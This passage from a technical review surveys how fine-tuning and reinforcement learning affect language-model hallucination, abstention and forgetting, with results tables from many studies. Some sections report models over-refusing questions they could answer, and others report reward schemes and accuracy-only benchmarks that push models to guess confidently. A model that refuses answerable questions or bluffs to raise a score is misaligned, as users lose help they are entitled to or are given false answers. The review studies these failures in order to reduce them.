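A biography may contain 20 facts the model knows and five it doesn't, so declining the whole request would withhold the 20 it knows. Wu and colleagues developed UNIT, which leaves the training answer unchanged and adds a "reflection" at the end. The reflection lists the claims the base model was unsure of, again defined as the most uncertain quarter by claim-conditioned probability. The user still gets the full answer, with a warning about which parts to check.

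They trained Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of human-written answers and measured how well the notes separated uncertain claims from certain ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of uncertain claims listed + share of certain claims left out of the note)

Listing claims at random would score 50%. The notes scored 59–72% with every training mixture that included LFRQA, a set of detailed answers that often require a search to write. With LIMA alone, they scored 51–53%, probably because only 171 LIMA answers had been changed. Overall, the answers themselves were about as truthful and helpful as those from ordinary SFT.

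The notes were much worse at identifying false claims. When Wu and colleagues tested how well the notes separated false claims from true ones, instead of uncertain claims from certain ones, balanced accuracy was only 50–55%. At 54%, for example, a note might list 34 of every 100 false claims and 26 of every 100 true ones. A reader who checked everything on the list would miss most of the false claims and check many true ones. Better training alone wouldn't solve this because, as noted earlier, the uncertainty score is only loosely related to truth.

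A model that reasons before answering can mark its doubts earlier and leave the doubtful parts out of the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, call this calibration-aware generation. They prepared the training data as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. An automatic checker splits each reasoning step into claims and searches for evidence for each one.
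3. If a large enough share of the claims in a step has support, the step gets the label "reliable". Otherwise, it gets the label "unreliable".
4. GPT-5 revises the answer to remove or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps, without adding new information.

The model then learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer, so it doesn't need to search when someone uses it. The labels record whether the claims are true, not whether the model knows them. The model has to rely on any internal signs that a claim might be wrong to predict the labels on new questions.

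Revising the answers raised their average factuality from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000. After training on 5,000 prompts, the models scored as follows on average across five tests of long answers:

| Model | Original | Trained to decline whole requests | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |

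Declining whole requests scores low partly because the scoring rule gives a refusal zero, the same as an answer with no supported claims. Becker and colleagues would have given each refusal 100%.

The rule also favors shorter answers in some cases. It combines precision, the share of claims with support, with the number of supported claims, but only counts these up to a limit K:

score = 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P = supported claims ÷ all claims, and R = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

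Suppose K is 20 and an answer makes 45 claims, 30 of them supported. Its score is 80%. If the model cuts the answer to 25 claims, 20 of them supported, the score rises to 89% even though the user gets ten fewer supported claims. This matters because the Qwen3 models' final answers became 56–63% shorter. Luo and colleagues say that the method doesn't make answers less informative overall, but a capped score isn't enough to fully establish that.

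Revising the answers and labelling their reliability both seem to matter. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on the revised answers without the labels gave an average of 67.8, and training on the labels without revising the answers gave 65.0. The labels affect what the model includes, since it wrote longer answers when the researchers changed some "unreliable" labels to "reliable" and shorter ones when they did the reverse.

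### Over-refusal and outdated labels

The most common objection to relabelling is that models learn to decline questions they could have answered. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that relabelling reduced accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The model lost more than a third of its correct answers on each dataset. In the studies by Gekhman and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, the losses were smaller, roughly 10–24% of the questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

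Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two problems with the labels. One is that very similar questions can get opposite labels. In the birthplace example, a question keeps its answer if the model luckily guessed "London" and is relabelled "I don't know" if the model guessed wrong, although the model knows equally little about both people. They compared the model's internal vectors for the questions and found that many questions relabelled "I don't know" had nearly the same vector as one that kept its answer.

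Their solution is to consider how consistent the model's answers are as well as whether they are correct. They keep the original answers for questions on which the model is right and most consistent, and use "I don't know" for those on which it is wrong and least consistent. They leave out the cases in between, which also tends to exclude firmly held false beliefs, such as the imaginary model's belief that Maja Jager was born in Copenhagen. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also selects training examples by confidence, but estimates it with a probe of the model's internal activations.

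The other problem is that the labels describe the model before training, and training can improve its ability to answer. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. Among the exam questions where the model had originally given the correct option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%. This figure counts even tiny increases, so it doesn't mean the model could now answer 69% of those questions.

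The R-Tuning results suggest that the effect can be large. Before training, LLaMA 13B answered 42% of the ParaRel questions in the training areas correctly, and ordinary SFT raised this to 67%. But the "I don't know" labels came from the untrained model's single attempt at each question, and the model trained on them gave an answer to only 44% of the test questions. It could probably have learned to give many of the 28 right answers it lost. Zhu and colleagues try to avoid this by first training the model briefly and dropping any "I don't know" example on which it improves.

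Outdated labels are also a practical problem for developers who train a model in many rounds, since each round can change what the model can recall. *KARL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning instead, adds that labels made for one model don't suit another, so developers must repeat the resource-intensive testing for each model.

### Recognizing ignorance or recognizing a type of question

*KARL* also argues that SFT teaches models to memorize patterns of refusal, which carry over poorly to new subjects. For example, a model might learn that questions about minor politicians usually get "I don't know" and decline them all, even those it could answer.

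Kang and colleagues' model trained with randomly placed "I don't know" labels didn't learn to decline unfamiliar questions more often, which is good evidence against the simplest version of this objection. But a model could still learn a mixture of the two, and the R-Tuning results in new subject areas suggest that model size matters. LLaMA 13B was clearly selective there, getting 76% of the questions it chose to answer right, compared with 42% for ordinary SFT on all questions. OpenLLaMA 3B declined 59% of the questions in new areas, but its accuracy on the rest was only 44%, compared with 39% for ordinary SFT, so it would have done almost as well by declining questions at random.

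Yang and colleagues' results are also mixed. The Multisample model declined nearly as many unknown questions on Non-AmbigQA as on TriviaQA, but it also declined more of the known ones (24%, compared with 16%). On 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, whose answers the model could not have known, the Confidence and Multisample models declined 80–87%, while the Absolute model declined only 34%. Some of these refusals may be a response to the topic, since every question was about scientific papers. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that SFT for honesty often generalized poorly in its experiments.

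A high refusal rate on unanswerable questions is weaker evidence that a model can tell what it does not know when the test includes no answerable questions. R-Tuning's main version declined 87–99% of questions that had false premises, involved invented concepts or had no answer for other reasons, while ordinary SFT models declined at most 35%. But these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. As reported earlier, their Recall Rewrite model declined more of both kinds than the model trained on human answers.

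Phi-4's impossible questions make it harder for a model to rely on wording. The questions about Amelia Earhart and Edgar Greenwood are identical except for the name, so the model has to use the name to decide whether to answer. It might still learn to decline any question with an unfamiliar name, but that is much closer to what developers want than relying on wording.

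## Can new facts be taught without adding errors?

Removing unknown claims from training answers, or replacing the answers with "I don't know", keeps new facts out of a model. But some developers want a model to learn new facts, such as details of a company's products or events since pretraining ended. Others don't need the new facts in their data but have too much data to check every claim. Several methods leave the training answers unchanged and instead change how the model learns from them.

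### Staying close to an earlier copy

Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes a model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself:

1. Train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the question-and-answer format.
2. Freeze a copy of this model as the "teacher".
3. Continue training the model, now the "student", on known and unknown facts together, and add a penalty when its probabilities differ from the teacher's.

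total loss = SFT loss + λ × average of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

The average covers the tokens of the training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The researchers also rescale both sets of probabilities with a temperature, which the formula omits.)

The teacher doesn't know the new facts, so the penalty might seem to stop the student from learning them. But for a single answer token, the loss is lowest when

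student's probability of y = (t + λ × teacher's probability of y) ÷ (1 + λ)

where t is 1 for the training answer and 0 for everything else. Suppose the training answer places the invented town of Bergadena in Greece, while the teacher gives Italy 40%, Spain 30%, Greece 10% and other countries 20%. Ordinary SFT pushes Greece toward 100%. With λ = 1, the student settles at Greece 55%, Italy 20%, Spain 15% and others 10%. Greece is now its most likely answer, but the change is smaller, so it should interfere less with facts about similar names. With λ = 4, Greece would reach only 28% and Italy would keep 32%, so the student would still get the new fact wrong.

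The table compares self-distillation with other ways of limiting change. All the models except the last were trained on the same mix of known and unknown facts. The test used other facts that the base model reliably knew.

| Training method | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on known test facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (pulls weights toward zero) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
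| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary SFT on known facts only | None in training | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced forgetting, measured from a peak accuracy of about 93%, from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B ended at about 95% accuracy with self-distillation, compared with 85–86% with ordinary SFT.

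Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes more heavily for weights that matter more to old knowledge. A stronger penalty raised accuracy on the test facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues argue that such penalties limit the size of a weight change regardless of how it affects answers. In their experiment with 10,000 name-like places, self-distillation worked about as well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens. Covering 76 random tokens gave no protection. The benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the probabilities of plausible alternative answers.

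A teacher copied from the model before any fine-tuning slowed the learning of new facts and gave the worst protection, while teachers copied at later epochs had already begun to forget.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a newer version on news from after the models' training data ended. The teacher has the correct answer in its prompt. The student does not, and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each step of that answer. They also tested an earlier method that trains the student on the teacher's probabilities at each step of the student's own attempted answers. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct scored as follows:

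| Training method | News questions | MMLU exam | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 65.5% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary SFT | 36.8% | 64.9% | 36.8% |
| Self-distillation on correct answers | 38.0% | 65.2% | 36.5% |
| Self-distillation on the student's attempts | 10.3% | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Both methods that taught the model the news cut its TruthfulQA score by more than 20 points, although its exam score barely changed. When the same model learned to use software tools, ordinary SFT lowered its TruthfulQA score by only about 6 points. Self-distillation can therefore preserve one kind of knowledge while making the model much less truthful on another test. Training on the model's own attempts avoided most of this loss but taught it few new facts, probably because a model that doesn't know the news rarely writes a correct answer to learn from.

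### Training only the attention layers

Developers who don't need the new facts can train only some of the model's weights. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model correctly answered 94.6% of the training questions whose answers it already knew, so it had learned the format. It learned almost none of the unknown facts and kept most of the facts it knew before training.

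How many new facts the model learns seems to affect its accuracy more than which weights are trained. Training one part of the feed-forward layers taught the model 8.6% of the unknown facts and left its accuracy on the test facts at 91.8%. Training another part taught it 24.2% of the unknown facts and left its accuracy at 88.3%.

It isn't clear how well attention-only training works in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention weights in these models is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that only training one part of those weights prevents it. Their figures for the small model contradict this.

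Freezing weights may also not reduce fabrication. The blind-guess argument implies that a model that can't store the new facts can still lower its loss by guessing.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues tested both methods on the 15,000 Alpaca examples mentioned earlier. Llama 3.3 70B identified examples that contained facts and wrote a question about each fact. The test used 229 of these questions, all about facts the base model reliably knew. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to the reference answers on 200 general instructions, with each tie counted as half a win.

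| Model | Accuracy on known facts | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Ordinary SFT and self-distillation differ by about 13 questions. Self-distillation's small advantage on general instructions could be due to chance, since the base model's score varied by two points across three evaluations. Attention-only training made the model somewhat less helpful than ordinary SFT did. Neither method required sorting the training answers into known and unknown, so both would take much less work to apply to a large dataset than a recall test.

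### Replaying old facts

Another way to protect old facts is to mix them into the new training data, which researchers call replay. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied replay in continued pretraining, where a model learns from plain text instead of questions and answers. They invented 120,000 people, taught small models about five-sixths of them, and then trained the models on the rest.

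Without replay of old biographies, the models forgot the first group of people. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights, slowed the forgetting but didn't reduce how much the models eventually forgot. When old biographies made up 10% of the new text, the models kept a substantial amount of what they knew. Replaying one biography of each person worked better than replaying two biographies of half the people. In Wang and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, replay helps because it changes the data, which determine where training ends up, while a weight penalty mostly changes how quickly it gets there.

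Developers who start from someone else's model often don't have its pretraining data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct write its own replay text. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced passages that resembled a medical paper, a discussion of Cinderella and a Python program. The researchers then taught it Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with a KL penalty for changing its predictions on that text. This almost eliminated the drop in its scores on general-knowledge tests.

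The penalty worked equally well on text from Olmo 3's pretraining data. But training Llama to predict that text in the ordinary way made forgetting worse, possibly because the text was new to it. Replay also can't increase a model's capacity. A tiny model already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English.

Replay text that the model writes itself seems to work better when it relates to the new facts. Wang and colleagues took the snippets of each new text that the model attended to most and used them as prompts for the original model. A small model trained on equal amounts of new and replayed text correctly predicted the first token of 56% of the old answers. The figure was 21% with an older method that generated replay text without such prompts, and 19% with random snippets. All three models learned the new facts about equally well.

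They also trained two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on a billion tokens of mostly legal text. Without replay, both models scored no better than guessing on MMLU, even on the law questions. With the prompted replay, they scored 31–32% on law and 40–42% on other subjects, so replay helped the models both use the new material and retain the old.

The amount of replay can be adjusted during training. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) monitored what a model was forgetting during continued pretraining and replayed more of that material. This matched or improved on carefully tuned fixed mixtures.

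Replay doesn't always prevent an early loss of accuracy. When Zucchet and colleagues added old biographies to fine-tuning on new people, accuracy on the old people still dropped at first, but it later recovered more than without replay.

A model can recover some forgotten facts without replay. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built a small network in which the answers to old facts came from two halves of a vocabulary. They then taught it new facts with answers from only one half. Accuracy on old facts with answers from the other half collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined.

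Training had moved the internal vectors of all the old facts in the same direction, toward the half with the new answers. Their positions relative to one another hardly changed, so the facts were still there. Once the network had learned the new facts individually, training moved the vectors back. A pretrained language model, however, recovered old facts only when the new subjects' names gave no clue to their answers. Real names often do, so developers can't count on this recovery.

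### Starting with half-known facts

*Gradual Learning* describes a staged method for expanding what a model can recall. Li and colleagues first trained the model on MaybeKnown facts, as described earlier, and then tested it again on the full set. Some facts it had rarely or never recalled were now MaybeKnown. In the second stage, they trained it on all the facts that were now MaybeKnown, plus a 20% sample of those now HighlyKnown as replay.

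The second stage raised accuracy on new questions from 33.0% to 33.8% for Qwen2 7B and from 39.2% to 39.6% for Llama 3 8B. Qwen2's accuracy on HighlyKnown questions rose from 85.0% to 86.9%, recovering some of the accuracy it lost in the first stage. Replay contributed little, since Qwen2 reached 33.6% on new questions without it. A third stage brought no further gain.

Li and colleagues report 24% more acquired knowledge, which sounds larger than these results because it compares the second stage's gain with the first's. The first stage added 15,533 facts to the HighlyKnown group in the training set, and the second added 3,732, increasing the size of the whole group by 7.5%.

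Little evidence also suggests that the method teaches facts the model has never stored. About 10,400 WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts moved to a higher knowledge category after the first stage, even though the model hadn't trained on them. But about 5,300 also moved up when the researchers tested the original model twice without training it. Accuracy on Unknown test questions rose only from 1.6% to 2.2% in the second stage. The method mostly improves recall of facts the model partly knows.

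### Learning the facts before the skill

None of these studies tested whether the methods reduce fabrication. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, provide some evidence for another method, which separates learning facts from learning to write answers. It uses two LoRA modules, which developers can attach to a model or remove:

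1. Split the training biographies into single statements, paraphrase each one several times, and train a "knowledge module" on them.
2. Freeze the knowledge module and train a "skill module" to write the full biographies with both modules attached.
3. Remove the knowledge module and use the base model with the skill module alone.

In step 2, the model has already learned the facts in the training answers, so it can lower its loss by retrieving them, without guessing. This is meant to train it to retrieve facts from the base model's memory in the same way later.

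The method works even with invented people, such as Avery Linwood. They are useful because the base model can't already have learned facts about them, as it may have about real people. The researchers created several versions of each person's facts, so one knowledge module might contain only Linwood's birth year and another only the birthplace. The prompt is always the same, but the training biography mentions only what the attached module contains. The skill module therefore can't learn one standard answer for Linwood and has to use whatever the model has stored.

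Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on biographies of 183 real people. The claim counts are estimates based on average length and accuracy.

| Training method | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Wikipedia biographies | 32.7% | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| SFT on people the model is likely to know | 41.2% | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 30.3% | 5.5 | 12.7 |
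| SFT on invented people | 15.4% | 3.2 | 17.4 |
| Prerequisite learning on invented people | 45.3% | 7.2 | 8.8 |

Prerequisite learning produced about five fewer false claims per biography than SFT on Wikipedia biographies, without reducing the number of correct ones. The gains were smaller on other tasks, from 69.9% to 74.4% on medical descriptions and from 46.4% to 47.9% on short questions, where the training data also included real facts.

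Training on the same invented biographies produced the least accurate model without the knowledge module and the most accurate one with it, which fits the blind-guess argument. But the model trained with ordinary SFT also had to learn several conflicting biographies of each person. It memorized many of the invented facts, while the skill module memorized almost none, so some of the difference in accuracy could come from forgetting real facts. Separating fabrication from forgetting would have required checking which facts about the 183 people the base model knew.

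They also trained a version to say "I don't know" when the knowledge module lacked a fact. It declined 85.6% of the questions the model couldn't answer, compared with 85.3% for a model trained by relabelling real questions. It wrongly declined 33.6% of the questions it could answer, compared with 35.5% for the relabelling model. Prerequisite learning thus improved what the model wrote about people much more than its accuracy in declining questions.

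In normal use, this method discards the new facts along with the knowledge module. A developer who wants to keep them could leave the module attached. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained two new modules on conflicting facts about people the skill module had never seen. One module's training data listed Mira Telka as an astrophysicist, and the other's listed her as an architect. With either module attached, the model gave the answer from that module's training data about 95% of the time. They did not report whether attaching a module made the model less accurate about real people.

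## Do preference training and reinforcement learning solve the problem?

Most of the methods described so far train a model to imitate fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores for answers it writes itself. The facts in these answers come from the model's weights, so the answers don't introduce facts the model has never learned. Preference training has the same advantage when the model writes both answers in each pair. In the FLAME study, preference training with DPO made biographies slightly more accurate when it used such pairs, and much less accurate when the preferred biographies drew on Wikipedia.

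The model's own answers can still be guesses, though. Suppose a model says that a person it knows nothing about was born in London, and happens to be right. If the score depends only on whether the answer is correct, this guess gets the same reward as a remembered fact. Whether the model learns to guess or to decline depends on the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know".

### When guessing pays

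Let r be the reward for a right answer, w the reward for a wrong one and a the reward for abstaining. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × r + (1 − p) × w

Answering is better than abstaining when this is more than a, which means

p > (a − w) ÷ (r − w)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. It stays the same if we add an equal amount to all three rewards or multiply them all by the same positive number.

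Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with two reward functions that differed only in the score for abstaining. The table applies both functions, along with ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, to the 400 strangers in the birthplace example. The model's best guess for each is London, which is right 20% of the time.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Average reward for "London" | Reward for abstaining | Best policy for the 400 strangers |
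|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 / −3 / −3 | 0% | −2 | −3 | "London" every time: 80 right, 320 wrong |
| +2 / −3 / 0 | 60% | −2 | 0 | Decline every time |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0 | "London" every time: 80 right, 320 wrong |

The first reward penalizes errors heavily but still encourages guessing, because it penalizes abstaining just as heavily. Whether a reward discourages guessing depends on how much lower it scores a wrong answer than an abstention.

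The experimental results matched the formula. Kang and colleagues used TriviaQA questions and the MMLU exam, adding a fifth option to MMLU for abstaining. Models trained with either reward favored the right answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, models trained with the first reward increasingly guessed at random, while those trained with the second increasingly abstained.

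Reinforcement learning also changes how a model guesses. SFT trains it to name each town about as often as the town occurs in the training answers, so it answers "London" for 20% of the strangers. If right answers are rewarded, the model gets the highest reward by answering "London" every time. It then gives all its probability to an answer that is right 20% of the time, so it is no longer calibrated. This may be why GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints that comparison from OpenAI's 2023 report.

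In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward in smaller steps. They trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
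| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At a threshold of 25%, a random guess among four options does as well as abstaining, and neither model declined any questions. As the threshold rose past Granite's original accuracy of 47%, the share of questions it declined rose from 7% to 78%. A model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would switch from always answering to always declining once the threshold passed its accuracy, and Granite came close to doing so. Qwen changed more gradually. At the highest threshold, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered, compared with 67.5% of all questions before training. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be chance.

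### Tests that punish abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind the talk mentioned earlier, applies this reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know", the threshold is zero and a model should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined give no credit for abstaining, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements.

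The paper recommends stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error. A right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, so answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

OpenAI's article announcing *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The last two rows of the table show those results with the penalties applied.

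| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Score if errors cost 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it makes almost three times as many errors. The models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of their training caused the difference. Still, OpenAI released a model with slightly lower accuracy and far fewer errors, so although accuracy-based tests put pressure on developers, they don't determine how developers train their models.

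Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. They also tried a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. On the ordinary test, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high ranking would have a reason not to use it. When the prompt stated how errors would count, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. (When errors cost nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

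All four models abstained more often when the prompt stated a higher threshold, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, without the extra check, their total scores were negative, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right.

### The limits of the reward model

Checking a short answer is easy if the developer has the correct one. Long answers have no single correct version, and checking every claim against Wikipedia during reinforcement learning is slow and expensive. Developers can instead train a reward model to predict the results of these checks, but the reward model is itself a language model with gaps in its knowledge.

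Kang and colleagues showed that these gaps also lead to blind guesses in reward models trained to judge whether answers are right. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were right, the reward model tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as right, and if they were all wrong, it tended to rate any such answer as wrong.

If the reward model overrates invented details, training encourages the assistant to invent more of them. This is more harmful than underrating true details that the reward model doesn't recognize, which teaches the assistant to leave them out.

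To avoid overrating, Kang and colleagues trained a "conservative" reward model on answers from Llama 2 7B, the base model it was built on. When the subject was unfamiliar, these answers were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. They also trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers, which often contained true claims that Llama couldn't judge. Both reward models learned to predict a score of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. Leaving a claim out scores zero, so including it raises an assistant's expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true.

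They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on human-written biographies and plot summaries and continued with reinforcement learning using each reward model. The table gives the share of claims that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

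Unlike most of the methods in earlier sections, this one didn't reduce the number of true claims. At every level of familiarity, the model trained with the conservative reward model made at least as many true claims as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The other model gave only a short description, which correctly said that the series featured puppets.

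Caution about unfamiliar claims may not explain the conservative reward model's whole advantage. That model learned from answers written by Llama and then scored answers from a fine-tuned version of Llama. The standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5's answers, so it had less training on the kinds of mistakes Llama makes. The conservative model might therefore have done better even if it had been no more cautious.

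### Penalizing wrong answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, rewarded short answers with +1 if they were right, −1 if they were wrong and 0 if the model abstained, which sets the threshold at 50%. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. Training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

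Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, both responses get −1, their advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has −1, so the model learns to abstain.

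The table shows averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without retrieved documents. Both models had already gone through assistant training.

| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 2.5 7B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% / 53.1% / 14.8% | 22.7% / 61.4% / 15.9% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% / 75.2% / 0% | 21.3% / 78.7% / 0% |
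| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% / 33.5% / 46.6% | 9.8% / 11.3% / 78.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% / 63.3% / 0% | 28.6% / 70.6% / 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% / 20.5% / 48.5% | 18.6% / 12.9% / 68.5% |

Results with the right-or-wrong reward suggest that training a model on its own answers isn't enough to prevent false ones. The model never had to imitate a fact it didn't know, yet it gave more false answers after training. Llama had declined about 15% of the questions and now answered them all, which raised its right answers by about 5 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 10.

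The three-way reward lowered Llama's rate of right answers by about 1 point and its rate of wrong answers by 33 points. The "I don't know" labels lowered its rate of right answers by 12 points and its rate of wrong answers by only 20. Qwen made fewer errors with the labels than with the three-way reward, but it also gave only about half as many right answers.

A model trained with the three-way reward can still misjudge its chances of being right. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama answered 8.2% of them correctly and 16.0% incorrectly. It should have answered only when it was more likely to be right than wrong, but only about a third of its answers were right.

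### Always abstaining and never abstaining

*KARL* reports that training with the same three-way reward can collapse. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining has a positive advantage in those groups. The model may therefore learn to abstain before it learns to recall more facts. In one run with 64 examples per batch, Llama 3.1 8B soon declined every question. When that happens, every response gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

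The method that *KARL* proposes changes the reward according to whether the group contains a right answer:

| Group of answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is right | Not applicable | −1 | +1 |

Training has two stages. In the first, half the examples use the new reward and the other half use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that the model practises recalling facts. The second stage uses the new reward for every example, to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

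The researchers trained the models on Natural Questions and also tested them on other subjects. BioASQ covers biomedicine, and ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions. Llama's results were as follows:

| Further training | Natural Questions: right / wrong / declined | BioASQ: right / wrong / declined | ARC-Challenge: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 55.8% / 43.9% / 0.3% | 81.7% / 18.0% / 0.3% |
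| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 24.8% / 18.4% / 56.8% | 27.9% / 6.5% / 65.6% | 10.3% / 1.9% / 87.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 66.0% / 34.0% / 0% | 82.4% / 17.6% / 0% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 39.0% / 4.0% / 57.0% | 71.9% / 10.0% / 18.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 57.7% / 9.5% / 32.8% | 80.0% / 10.9% / 9.1% |

Here the right-or-wrong reward made Llama's answers more accurate and reduced its errors, the opposite of what happened in *TruthRL*. Llama had declined to answer only 6% of Natural Questions before training, so few abstentions could turn into errors, and it learned to answer many more questions correctly. Qwen 2.5 7B had declined 32.5%, and its errors rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. The effect of this reward on errors therefore depends on how often the model abstained before training and how much it can still learn to recall.

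Whether KARL is better than the fixed reward depends on how heavily errors count. On Natural Questions, Llama gave about 8 percentage points more right answers with KARL than with the fixed reward, and 5 points more wrong ones. If errors and right answers have equal weight, KARL scores 26.0 and the fixed reward 23.4. If errors have three times the weight, KARL scores −7.4 and the fixed reward 0.4. With equal weights, which the fixed reward itself uses, KARL did better in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four sets of questions, with the exception of Qwen on Natural Questions. This suggests that the fixed reward often made models more cautious than intended.

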